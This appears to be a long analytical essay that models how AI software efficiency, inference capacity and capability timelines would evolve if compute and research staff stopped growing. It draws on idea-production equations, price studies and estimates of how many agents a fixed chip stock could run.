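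## A growth model of software progress when inputs stop growing

A laboratory whose compute and staff stop growing can still do as much research each year as before, but its software will keep improving at the old rate only if each doubling of efficiency takes no more work than the last. Economists have long studied the same problem for whole economies, where growth has depended on ever more researchers. Their standard equation can be used to estimate how quickly software progress would slow.

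### The idea-production equation

The equation comes from Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models made the growth rate proportional to the amount of research, so twice as many researchers would mean twice the growth. Jones objected that this did not fit the record of industrialised economies, where research had expanded enormously without a matching rise in growth. In the notation that forecasters now use for AI, the revised equation is

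dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the efficiency of software, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. E is research effort, which might mean researchers, compute for experiments or a mixture of the two, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes the effect of doing more research at the same time. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in scaling laws, describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

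g = θ · E^λ / A^β

If β is zero, A drops out, and constant effort produces the same percentage improvement every year. The argument for fast progress without more hardware depends on this. If β is positive, the percentage improvement shrinks as A rises.

*Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) describes two opposing effects. Past discoveries can make researchers more productive, but they can also make new discoveries harder to find, just as each fish caught in a pond makes the next harder to catch. When β is between 0 and 1, the first effect is stronger, so the same effort adds more to A each year, but its percentage growth rate still falls. When β is above 1, the absolute additions shrink too.

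There is strong evidence that β is positive in most fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results across the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). Effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed somewhat, so each unit of research contributed 41 times less to growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Assuming λ is 1, they estimated a β of 3.4 for the whole economy, between 2.5 and 7.2 for most crop yields, and only 0.2 for chips. β was negative only for one of their two measures for cotton.

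Research productivity in chips fell 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. The figure for chips is still low because chip density grew about 35% a year, so productivity fell little for each doubling in density. AI software may be similar, since it has also improved very quickly while its inputs multiplied. But chipmakers kept adding researchers throughout, so the comparison gives only limited reassurance about progress once inputs stop growing.

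### Growth while inputs are growing

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate, g_E. Software can grow at a constant rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction E^λ / A^β grow equally fast. The top grows at λ · g_E and the bottom at β · g, so

g = (λ/β) · g_E

Software growth tends to return to this steady state. If software grows faster than the steady-state rate, A^β outpaces E^λ and growth slows, and if it grows more slowly, growth speeds up. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to software R&D (r), is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5 and cumulative effort doubles every year, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year.

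In this model, software progress can continue at a constant rate only if inputs keep growing. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice must keep running to stay in the same place. They warn that growth could slow if research inputs grew more slowly. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* adds that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for over 50 years, partly because of rising education and research intensity. The leading AI laboratories' growing share of the world's compute gives software progress a similar temporary boost.

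### Growth after inputs stop

Now suppose research effort freezes. Set A to 1 at the start of the freeze and let g be the growth rate at that moment. With E constant, θ · E^λ stays equal to g, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = g · A^(1−β)

Moving the terms in A to the left gives A^(β−1) dA = g dt. Integrating from the start of the freeze to time t gives

(A^β − 1) / β = g · t

and solving for A gives

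A(t) = (1 + β · g · t)^(1/β)

For software that had been improving 3× a year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1. If β is 0.5, efficiency grows by a factor of (1 + 0.5 × 1.1 × 5)², or about 14, over five years of frozen inputs. If β is 1, the gain is about 6.5×. If the old rate had continued, the gain would have been 3⁵, or 243×.

| Years of frozen inputs | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Old rate continues (β = 0) |
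|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7× | 2.4× | 2.1× | 3× |
| 2 | 6.2× | 4.4× | 3.2× | 9× |
| 5 | 41× | 14× | 6.5× | 243× |
| 10 | 334× | 42× | 12× | 59,049× |

Progress slows but doesn't stop when inputs stop growing. Five years with frozen inputs bring as much improvement as 1.7 years did before the freeze if β is 1, and as much as 2.4 years did if β is 0.5. By the end of the fifth year, efficiency is rising at about 1.2× a year if β is 1 and 1.3× if β is 0.5. The slowdown is easy to miss early on, since even with β at 1 the first year's gain is 2.1× instead of 3×, a difference well within the error of the usual estimates.

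The growth rate halves after 1/(β · g) years, which is 11 months if β is 1 and 22 months if β is 0.5. In the steady state, β · g equals λ · g_E, the earlier growth rate of research effort, adjusted for duplicated work. Progress therefore slows faster if it depended more on growing inputs. If software improved 3× a year, β is 1 if adjusted effort also tripled each year and 0.5 if it grew 1.7× a year. The survey-based figures from the forecasting team cited above imply that adjusted effort grew roughly 1.4–1.9× a year, which would put β between 0.3 and 0.6 and the five-year software gain between 12× and 23×.

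In this model, software improvement has a ceiling if research effort shrinks at a steady rate. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, finds that living standards rise without limit but ever more slowly when the population is constant, and approach a ceiling when it declines. The frozen-input formula is the limit of that calculation as the rate of decline goes to zero. If laboratories cut staff and let old chips wear out, so that adjusted effort fell 10% a year, software that had been improving 3× a year would improve at most 11-fold from then on if β is 1, or 39-fold if β is 0.5.

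### What continued hiring adds

During a chip shortage, a laboratory with money can keep adding researchers. To allow for this, forecasters replace E with a mixture of compute K and labour L, weighted by a number w between 0 and 1:

effort = K^(1−w) · L^w

The steady state becomes

g = r · [(1 − w) · g_K + w · g_L]

where g_K and g_L are the growth rates of compute and labour. If compute stops growing, the first term disappears, but software growth falls only to r · w · g_L instead of zero. Continued hiring puts a floor under the rate of progress.

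Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated these quantities for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7× a year and staff 2.3×. They set compute's weight at 0.67, its approximate share of research spending, which leaves 0.33 for labour. With software improving 3× a year, r is ln 3 divided by (0.67 × ln 3.7 + 0.33 × ln 2.3), or about 0.95.

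The weights matter a good deal, and there is some confusion about which input gets which. Whitfill and colleagues cite the same estimate in an appendix to their time-horizon paper but assign the 0.67 weight to labour instead of compute. The table shows the long-run rate of software progress under each choice, with r set to 0.95. The first row uses the 1.6× annual staff growth from their appendix, and the second uses the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves.

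| | Labour's weight one-third | Labour's weight two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Compute frozen, staff growing 1.6× a year | 1.16× | 1.35× |
| Staff frozen, compute growing 1.49× a year | 1.29× | 1.13× |

The first column follows the original estimate and is probably the better guide. On those figures, flat funding would slow software progress less than a complete halt in chip supply, as long as chips kept getting cheaper. Both rates of progress are far below 3×.

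Software progress would take years to slow to the floor. With compute frozen, β at 1 and labour's weight at one-third, continued hiring raises the five-year gain from 6.5× to about 9×. Efficiency is still rising about 1.3× a year at the end of the fifth year. With β at 0.5, hiring raises the gain from 14× to 19×. Hiring therefore makes up only a small part of the shortfall from 243×. The floor also depends on staff growing by a constant percentage, which becomes harder as a laboratory gets larger.

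### From slower software to later milestones

Whitfill and colleagues used the idea-production equation to forecast time horizons. They assumed that time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute. Its growth rate is then

growth of time horizon = ε · (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. They estimated ε at 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

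They also assumed that compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic research, and that it grows in proportion to training compute. In the steady state, A then grows r times as fast as compute, so

growth of time horizon = ε · (1 + r) · growth of compute

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute grew at a steady rate. The researchers inferred that ε had been constant, which makes growth in time horizon proportional to growth in compute.

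The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–30 rate afterwards. On this path, growth stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI agents are projected to reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years.

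The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further away, so more of the progress toward it happens after the slowdown. Suppose time horizon doubles every 7 months until month 28 and every 14 months after that. A milestone four doublings away still arrives in month 28, but one eight doublings away arrives in month 84 instead of month 56.

If inputs suddenly stop growing, calculating software progress requires the full equation, because the proportional rule applies only in the steady state and would imply that progress stops immediately. If software efficiency starts out growing 3× a year and training compute stays flat, the five-year software gains of 6.5× and 14× raise time horizon by factors of about 2.3 and 3.3. Doubling every seven months would have raised it about 380-fold over the same period. Most of the difference comes from the combination of flat training compute and slowing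 software progress, and neither alone would have so large an effect.

### How far to trust the forecast

The researchers' test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families supports a roughly constant ε, but it has only 30 data points, spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. They inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

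More importantly, the test can't show whether algorithmic research needs compute. The training method is nearly fixed within each family, so the test can show how compute affects time horizon but not how it affects the discovery of new methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with a constant ε would predict the same lines.

When the researchers allowed for the slight flattening at the top of the lines, the fit improved and the delays grew longer. A one-week time horizon at 50% reliability was delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast. If extra compute helps less at larger scales, the main forecast understates the delay.

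Treating compute as the only research input is a stronger assumption, and it rules out a software intelligence explosion. The researchers defend it as plausible and simple. Adding human labour in their appendix makes little difference, with halved compute growth reducing time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation still assumes that labour and compute each have a fixed share of influence on progress. The only direct estimates of how easily one can replace the other, from Whitfill and Wu, support opposite conclusions. If skilled researchers can get the same results from far fewer experiments, progress would slow less than the forecast suggests.

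The steady state is also hard to test, because compute, staff and software all rose at fairly steady rates, and r is the ratio that makes the equation fit. A β of zero would fit the same data. The economic evidence makes that unlikely, but it comes from other fields.

Time horizons have grown faster since early 2024, but frontier training compute has not clearly accelerated. If experiment compute did not accelerate either, the proportional rule has already failed. The faster trend also means that the dates of 2029 and 2033 are probably too late, though the relative delay from slower compute growth could still be about right.

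### Estimates of r

The effect of any slowdown in inputs depends on r, and estimates of r vary widely. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives estimates for chess, four other kinds of software and the American economy. Ho and Whitfill add estimates for language models.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
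| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software | Authors of relevant papers | Medians above 1 |
| Language models | Published papers | Central estimate above 1 |
| Language models | OpenAI's compute and staff | About 0.95 |
| American economy | Research spending adjusted for wages | 0.25–0.32 |

Most of the interest in r comes from the possibility that AI systems will do the research themselves, in which case a value above 1 could make progress accelerate. When humans do the research and inputs stop growing, progress slows at any finite r, including values above 1. The slowdown is more gradual if r is high because of a low β.

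The chess estimate is the most reliable because Stockfish's developers record how much each update improves the program and how many tests they ran. Converting the improvements into equivalent computing time gives a detailed history from 2013 to 2024. The standard error still allows values between roughly 0.5 and 1.1. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network, so a smooth curve can miss much of what happens over a few years.

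For the other kinds of software, researchers had only an average rate of progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, combined that single number with assumptions about plausible values of the exponents, so the results depend heavily on those assumptions. They also said that any measure of research effort should, at a minimum, explain progress better than a model in which effort has no effect, but often no measure meets this standard.

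Research effort is hard to measure partly because fields and organizations use each other's ideas. Transformers use shortcut connections developed for computer vision, but a count of language papers omits the work that produced them. Similarly, a measure based on OpenAI's compute and staff omits the academic research the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill think that including academia would raise r, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. The combined inputs would then have doubled fewer times for the same software progress.

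Uncertainty about the rate of software progress affects r even more. If software improved 10× a year instead of 3×, the OpenAI estimate of r would rise from 0.95 to 2.0. If selection bias inflated the measured rate as much as Whitfill's first-pass correction suggests, r would fall to about 0.1. The usual estimates also inflate r by an unknown amount because, according to Epoch AI, they credit scale-dependent gains to research effort.

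Once the starting rate is known, how quickly progress slows under frozen inputs depends only on β, so knowing the ratio r is not enough to predict it. If r is 1, λ and β could both be 1, which gives a five-year gain of 6.5×, or both be 0.5, which gives 14×. The individual values of λ and β are even less certain than their ratio. Some earlier estimates put λ above 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic.

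r may also change over time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that returns fall as software approaches the limits of efficiency. Progress during a long freeze would then slow more quickly than the formula predicts, though the effect would be small if those limits are far away.

Ho and Whitfill think better experiments would now be more informative than further statistical analysis of historical data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. This would separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. But an experiment on methods for the largest models would need enough compute to train one, so only a few laboratories could run it.

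## Inference efficiency and the number of AI workers on a fixed chip stock

Better software can also get more out of a fixed stock of chips after training. Running a trained model, called inference, takes compute, and inference efficiency is how much useful output a given amount of hardware produces. If it triples, the same chips can run three times as many copies of a model or, in some cases, run each copy faster. A company that uses its models as workers could then triple its workforce without buying more chips, even if training methods had not improved.

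### Counting workers

A rough estimate of how many AI workers a stock of chips can run at once is

workers = (chips × usable FLOP/s per chip) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per worker)

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and can use 40% of that speed. Together the chips provide 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the chips can process 200 million tokens per second. If each AI worker generates 50 tokens per second, the company can run 4 million workers.

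A model that did the same work with a third of the FLOP per token would raise the number of workers from 4 million to 12 million. If a new model instead needed a third as many tokens per job, the company would still have 4 million workers, but each would finish three times as many jobs. Tokens per second would not measure the second gain.

The simple formula overestimates the number of workers because models process input as well as generate output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, an open model from China's Moonshot, answering a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. The model processes nine tokens for every one it generates, and relating each token to the earlier ones nearly doubles the work. An output token therefore takes about 17 times as much chip time as two FLOP per active parameter would suggest. At that ratio, the company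 could run about 240,000 workers instead of 4 million.

Most of the text an agent needs at each step is the same as at the step before, so a server can avoid much of the reading by storing and reusing its earlier results. SemiAnalysis describes this reuse as extremely high in agent workloads. The stored results take up a lot of memory, however.

### Why memory matters

To generate a token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to its processors, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's example uses a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which together can move 576 terabytes per second. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and takes up 500 gigabytes, so the rack needs about 0.87 milliseconds to read it once. In that time, the processors could do the arithmetic on those parameters for nearly 10,000 tokens.

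Servers therefore handle many users in one batch. They read the parameters once and use them to write the next token for everyone. Each user still adds some memory traffic, because the model also has to read its stored results for that user's text. For B users who each want 1,000 tokens, Epoch AI calculates

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first expression is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. The server can do both at once, reading new requests while it writes answers to old ones, so the total time is the longer of the two. The two times are equal at about 869 users. The table applies the formula to three batch sizes.

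| Users in the batch | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 3,000 | 4.50 s | 667,000 | 222 |

Going from 100 to 869 users raises total output sixfold and slows each user by less than a third. Beyond 869 users, total output stops rising, and each additional user slows the others. Real servers do worse than this ideal. After adding speculative decoding, a technique described below, and calibrating the model against 111 test runs, Epoch AI estimates about 400,000 tokens per second per rack. At 35 tokens per second each, roughly the slowest speed users will accept, a rack could serve about 11,000 users, or 160 per chip.

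Running fewer but faster workers can waste most of a system's capacity. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system from the benchmarking group MLCommons. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per request. With five requests, each ran five times as fast, at 161 tokens per second, but total output fell 98%, to 804 tokens per second.

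The number of workers also depends on how much text each one has to keep track of. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. At 35 tokens per second per worker, that is about 570 million workers in the first case and 14 million in the second. The estimate treats every request as new, so it understates what the chips could do for agents that reuse earlier results. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the balance between arithmetic, memory speed and memory size varies widely with the agent's task and the model's design, so no single number of workers per chip fits every task and model.

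### How software saves chip time

Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. It therefore does about 3% of the parameter arithmetic of a "dense" model of the same size, which uses all of its parameters for every token. It saves much less memory, because the server has to store every parameter and, in a large batch, read nearly all of them at each step. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compared open models by price and by score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Mixture-of-experts models were often the cheapest way to get a high score, while dense models were cheaper for low scores, possibly because dividing a small model leaves experts that are too small to be useful. But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain some of their advantage.

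Compact attention caches reduce the amount of stored data that a model has to read for each user. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache to about 35 kilobytes per token. This requires three to four times as much arithmetic for attention when generating text, which is usually worthwhile because the processors would otherwise be waiting for data. A conversation of 128,000 tokens still takes about 4.5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, so it can hold fewer than 3,000 such conversations alongside the model.

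Lower-precision arithmetic uses fewer digits for each number. Storing Kimi's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the model from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, so the server can read it four times as fast. Rounding the numbers too coarsely makes a model less accurate. Little room is left to improve, since even 1-bit parameters would save only another factor of four. Older chips in a frozen stock may also be unable to calculate in the newest formats.

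In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves the large model a pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of generating text at a given batch size, but raises total output by only 1.6–2×, because it doesn't speed up processing input. Speculative decoding also requires extra arithmetic, so it increases output only when memory is the bottleneck.

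The gains from these techniques overlap. Batching and speculative decoding, for example, both use processors that would otherwise be idle, so speculation adds little on a server with a large enough batch. Epoch AI's calibration suggests that servers already achieve about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, so better engineering could give at most another 1.5× where arithmetic is the bottleneck and 3.3× where memory is.

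Progress in training could keep reducing inference costs for longer, by producing smaller models that do the same work or models that need fewer tokens. Distillation helps make models smaller, though it also inflates some estimates of training efficiency. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. A model below a certain size probably also cannot be a good general agent, however its developer trains it.

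Shorter reasoning can cut inference costs substantially within months. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, almost 9× fewer. Each of its tokens cost around three times as much, so the total cost fell about 3×, equivalent to 5× a year.

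### How fast prices are falling

Outsiders can't observe how efficiently companies run their models, so researchers use prices instead. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports the fastest decline among recent estimates. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, which has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year, since 2023.

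The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that it falls 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. The rate also varies by subject, from 7–10× a year for games to 16–19× for mathematics. In their most striking example, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

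Some of the early price decline probably wasn't due to efficiency, because the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors catch up. One reader of the article also objected that AI companies sell at a loss. That could explain low prices, but it explains a continuing fall only if the losses keep growing relative to costs. If a company always charges half its costs, its prices still fall at the same rate as its costs.

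Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated how this cost changed over time for models with the same score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance. The cost fell 5–10× a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming, though they had only 21 data points for programming. An earlier study by Epoch AI found declines of 9× to 900× a year. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they count all the tokens that reasoning models use, and partly because they leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

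The researchers looked at open models alone to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can run these models, so companies can't charge much more than the cost of the chips. Dividing the remaining price decline by the fall in hardware prices left about 3× a year, which they attribute to algorithms. They consider this similar to an experimental result that energy efficiency, after controlling for hardware, improved 3.1× between 2023 and 2025. But a 3.1× gain over two years would be only about 1.8× a year.

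Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a slower decline in a much larger dataset, which combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. One likely reason the decline is slower is that Zhu's index covers the market broadly, while the other studies follow the cheapest models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, they also found a slower decline, by almost a factor of two. The price trend for the cheapest models is more relevant to a company deciding what to run on a fixed stock of chips.

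Zhu's other results are harder to dismiss. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate. All the price studies rely on benchmarks, so they may have the same weakness. Zhu also found that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

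### What better chips contribute

A frozen chip stock would miss out on more than the growth in FLOP, because new chips have improved faster at inference than at arithmetic. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its total computing speed grew 2.6×. The ratio, about 1.8, is the gain from chips better suited to agents. The estimate is based on chip sales and an index from Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second.

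The difference between two chip generations can be larger still. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) claims that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as its GB300 systems. This is Nvidia's own best case, and a typical customer would probably gain less. But if electricity were the limiting resource, a company that could still replace old chips would be much better off than one that couldn't.

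If hardware capacity grows 4.6× a year and software efficiency grows 3×, the number of workers of a given ability that the world's chips can run grows about 14× a year. Once the chip stock is fixed, that number would grow 3× a year. On a logarithmic scale, this is 42% of the earlier growth, almost the same share as for training when software improves 3× a year.

The software rate of 3× may include some hardware progress. Gundlach and colleagues corrected for a general trend in the price of AI chips. If that correction left out the extra 1.8× from better memory and communication, software accounted for only about 1.7× a year, and only about a quarter of the growth would continue under a freeze. This estimate is rough because the price data end in November 2025 and the hardware figure mostly describes the year after.

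### How many agents could run

The stock of chips will soon be able to run a very large number of agents, even if it then stops growing. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate of how many agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. The estimate converts expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production, into an equivalent number of GB300 chips, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. It counts each agent as one continuous session of the kind of model that powers Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

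Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models. Since agents can work all 168 hours of a week, this equals the working hours of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the low end of the range, and 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

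These are upper limits on hours of work. They assume that every chip runs agents all the time, leaving none for training or experiments, and delays in building data centres could keep some chips idle. An hour of an agent's work may also be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. It is also unclear whether there would be enough demand. Even if only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, revenue would have to reach $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold annually, they would be earning about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

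If the chip stock then stopped growing and software efficiency rose 3× a year, the maximum number of agents as capable as today's frontier models would grow from 30–170 million to between 270 million and 1.5 billion after two years. At 1.7× a year, it would reach about 90–490 million. Either would be a large increase in the number of workers, without making each one more capable.

Very fast workers would be harder to provide on the same chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that a leading company could run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. It assumed considerable algorithmic progress and mostly specialised inference chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, ordinary AI chips serve many users very well at moderate speed but are less suited to extremely fast responses, and laboratories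 such as OpenAI are evaluating systems built for that purpose. If the freeze came before companies had bought such systems, they could run many workers but relatively few very fast ones.

### From more workers to more capability

Adding copies of a model raises capability only if the model can sometimes solve the problem and there is a way to tell which answer is right. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a computer can check the answers. If 100 copies each make one independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63%. With 300 copies, it is 95%. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of computation at inference.

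Inference efficiency can improve models more directly by reducing the compute needed for training. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task is inference. If a developer uses three-quarters of a run's compute for attempts and a quarter for adjusting the model, making inference three times as efficient halves the run's total compute. Further gains save less and less, because the compute needed for adjusting the model stays the same.

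Frontier models have also become much more expensive to use, while older capabilities have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3–18× a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If a fixed stock of chips can complete a million tasks a day with today's best model, and next year's best model needs six times as much compute per task, the same chips could complete about 170,000 tasks a day with the new model. The chips' owner could run many AI workers at the old level of capability or fewer at the new one.

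The best models would probably still improve under such a limit, though more slowly. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant, scores on GPQA improved at about half the usual rate. Progress in mathematics and programming depended much less on rising costs, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each use of a model much more expensive. The same amount of money buys more computation each year as chips get cheaper, so a fixed chip stock would be a tighter limit than a constant cost.

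### Are high inference costs temporary?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the shift to reasoning models creates a lasting economic burden. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so developers must spend more on inference to get the benefit. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference on every task.

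Ord also argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. OpenAI published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, the mathematics competition. Using about 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised the score from around 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same improvement, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much training compute.

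Epoch AI agreed that reinforcement learning works largely through longer outputs and that using more inference is often cheaper for tasks a model can already do. It was less convinced by the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts had few points. Methods may also have improved since then. In one study at much smaller scales, a newer form of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one.

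Epoch AI's main objection was that high inference costs don't last. Ord compared models that were the best available at release, which leaves out how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. Epoch AI estimated that this cost falls by very roughly 5–10× a year. At 10× a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

This is a good reply while hardware keeps improving, but part of the decline comes from cheaper chips. With only the 3× a year from software, the $50,000 task would still cost about $5,600 after two years and take more than four years to reach $500. Ord's concern also remains for work that needs the newest models, because users of those models pay the high initial cost of each new capability. On a fixed stock of chips, the extra computation for every such task has to be taken from other uses.

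## Whether software gains alone could sustain short timelines

The argument's last premise is that software progress on fixed hardware would be large enough to keep timelines short. Whether this is true depends on how much more effective compute very capable systems need and how quickly better software could supply it.

### Years to a thousandfold gain

The table shows how long developers would take, under different assumptions, to reach a level of capability that needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best models. It also shows the times for a much smaller gap and a much larger one. The 1.7× row assumes that a freeze halves the logarithmic rate of software progress, which Forethought's test of scale dependence suggested might happen. The last two rows use the idea-production equation, with software initially improving 3× a year.

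| Assumption | 10× gap | 1,000× gap | 1,000,000× gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5× a year, software 3× | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Compute frozen, software stays at 10× | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| Compute frozen, software stays at 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| Compute frozen, software slows to 1.7× | 4.2 years | 12.6 years | 25 years |
| All research inputs frozen, β = 0.5 | 3.9 years | 56 years | about 1,800 years |
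| All research inputs frozen, β = 1 | 8.2 years | 909 years | about 910,000 years |

The disagreement over whether software improves 3× or 10× a year changes the time needed to close a thousandfold gap by about three years. Closing it would take decades or centuries longer if software could not keep up that pace on fixed inputs.

A better measurement of past software progress would also narrow the forecast for a freeze in inputs. If the same growth in research effort produced progress of 10× a year instead of 3×, ideas must be getting harder to find more slowly. The survey-based figures for research effort imply a β of 0.3 to 0.6 if software has been improving 3× a year, and a thousandfold gain on frozen inputs then takes 21 to 94 years. If software has been improving 10× a year, they imply a β of about 0.15 to 0.28, and the gain takes only 5 to 9 years.

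The longest times in the table are only illustrations, because no laboratory would keep its staff constant for centuries. If research staff kept growing 1.6× a year, the estimates for OpenAI imply that software progress would eventually settle at about 1.16× a year, and the time would fall from 909 years to less than 47.

Nobody knows how large the gap is. Judging by the Llama models, a thousandfold increase in effective compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 30 points. For comparison, the record score rose 40 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. The relationship that Whitfill and colleagues estimated implies that the same thousandfold increase would lengthen time horizons about 23-fold. An agent able to complete tasks that take a person one working day could then complete tasks that take about a month of working days. Forecasters disagree about whether such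 an agent could do nearly all cognitive work.

Forecasts can also depend heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. Epoch AI's guide gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, which estimates the compute needed for human-level AI by comparison with biology. The model's original median date was around 2050. The writer Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

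### How much room is left

Software can keep improving for long only if today's methods are far from the best possible ones. The strongest evidence that they are is how little data people need to learn. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which Patel calls close to a millionfold difference. People learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much data, even if people's earlier physical experience counts as training.

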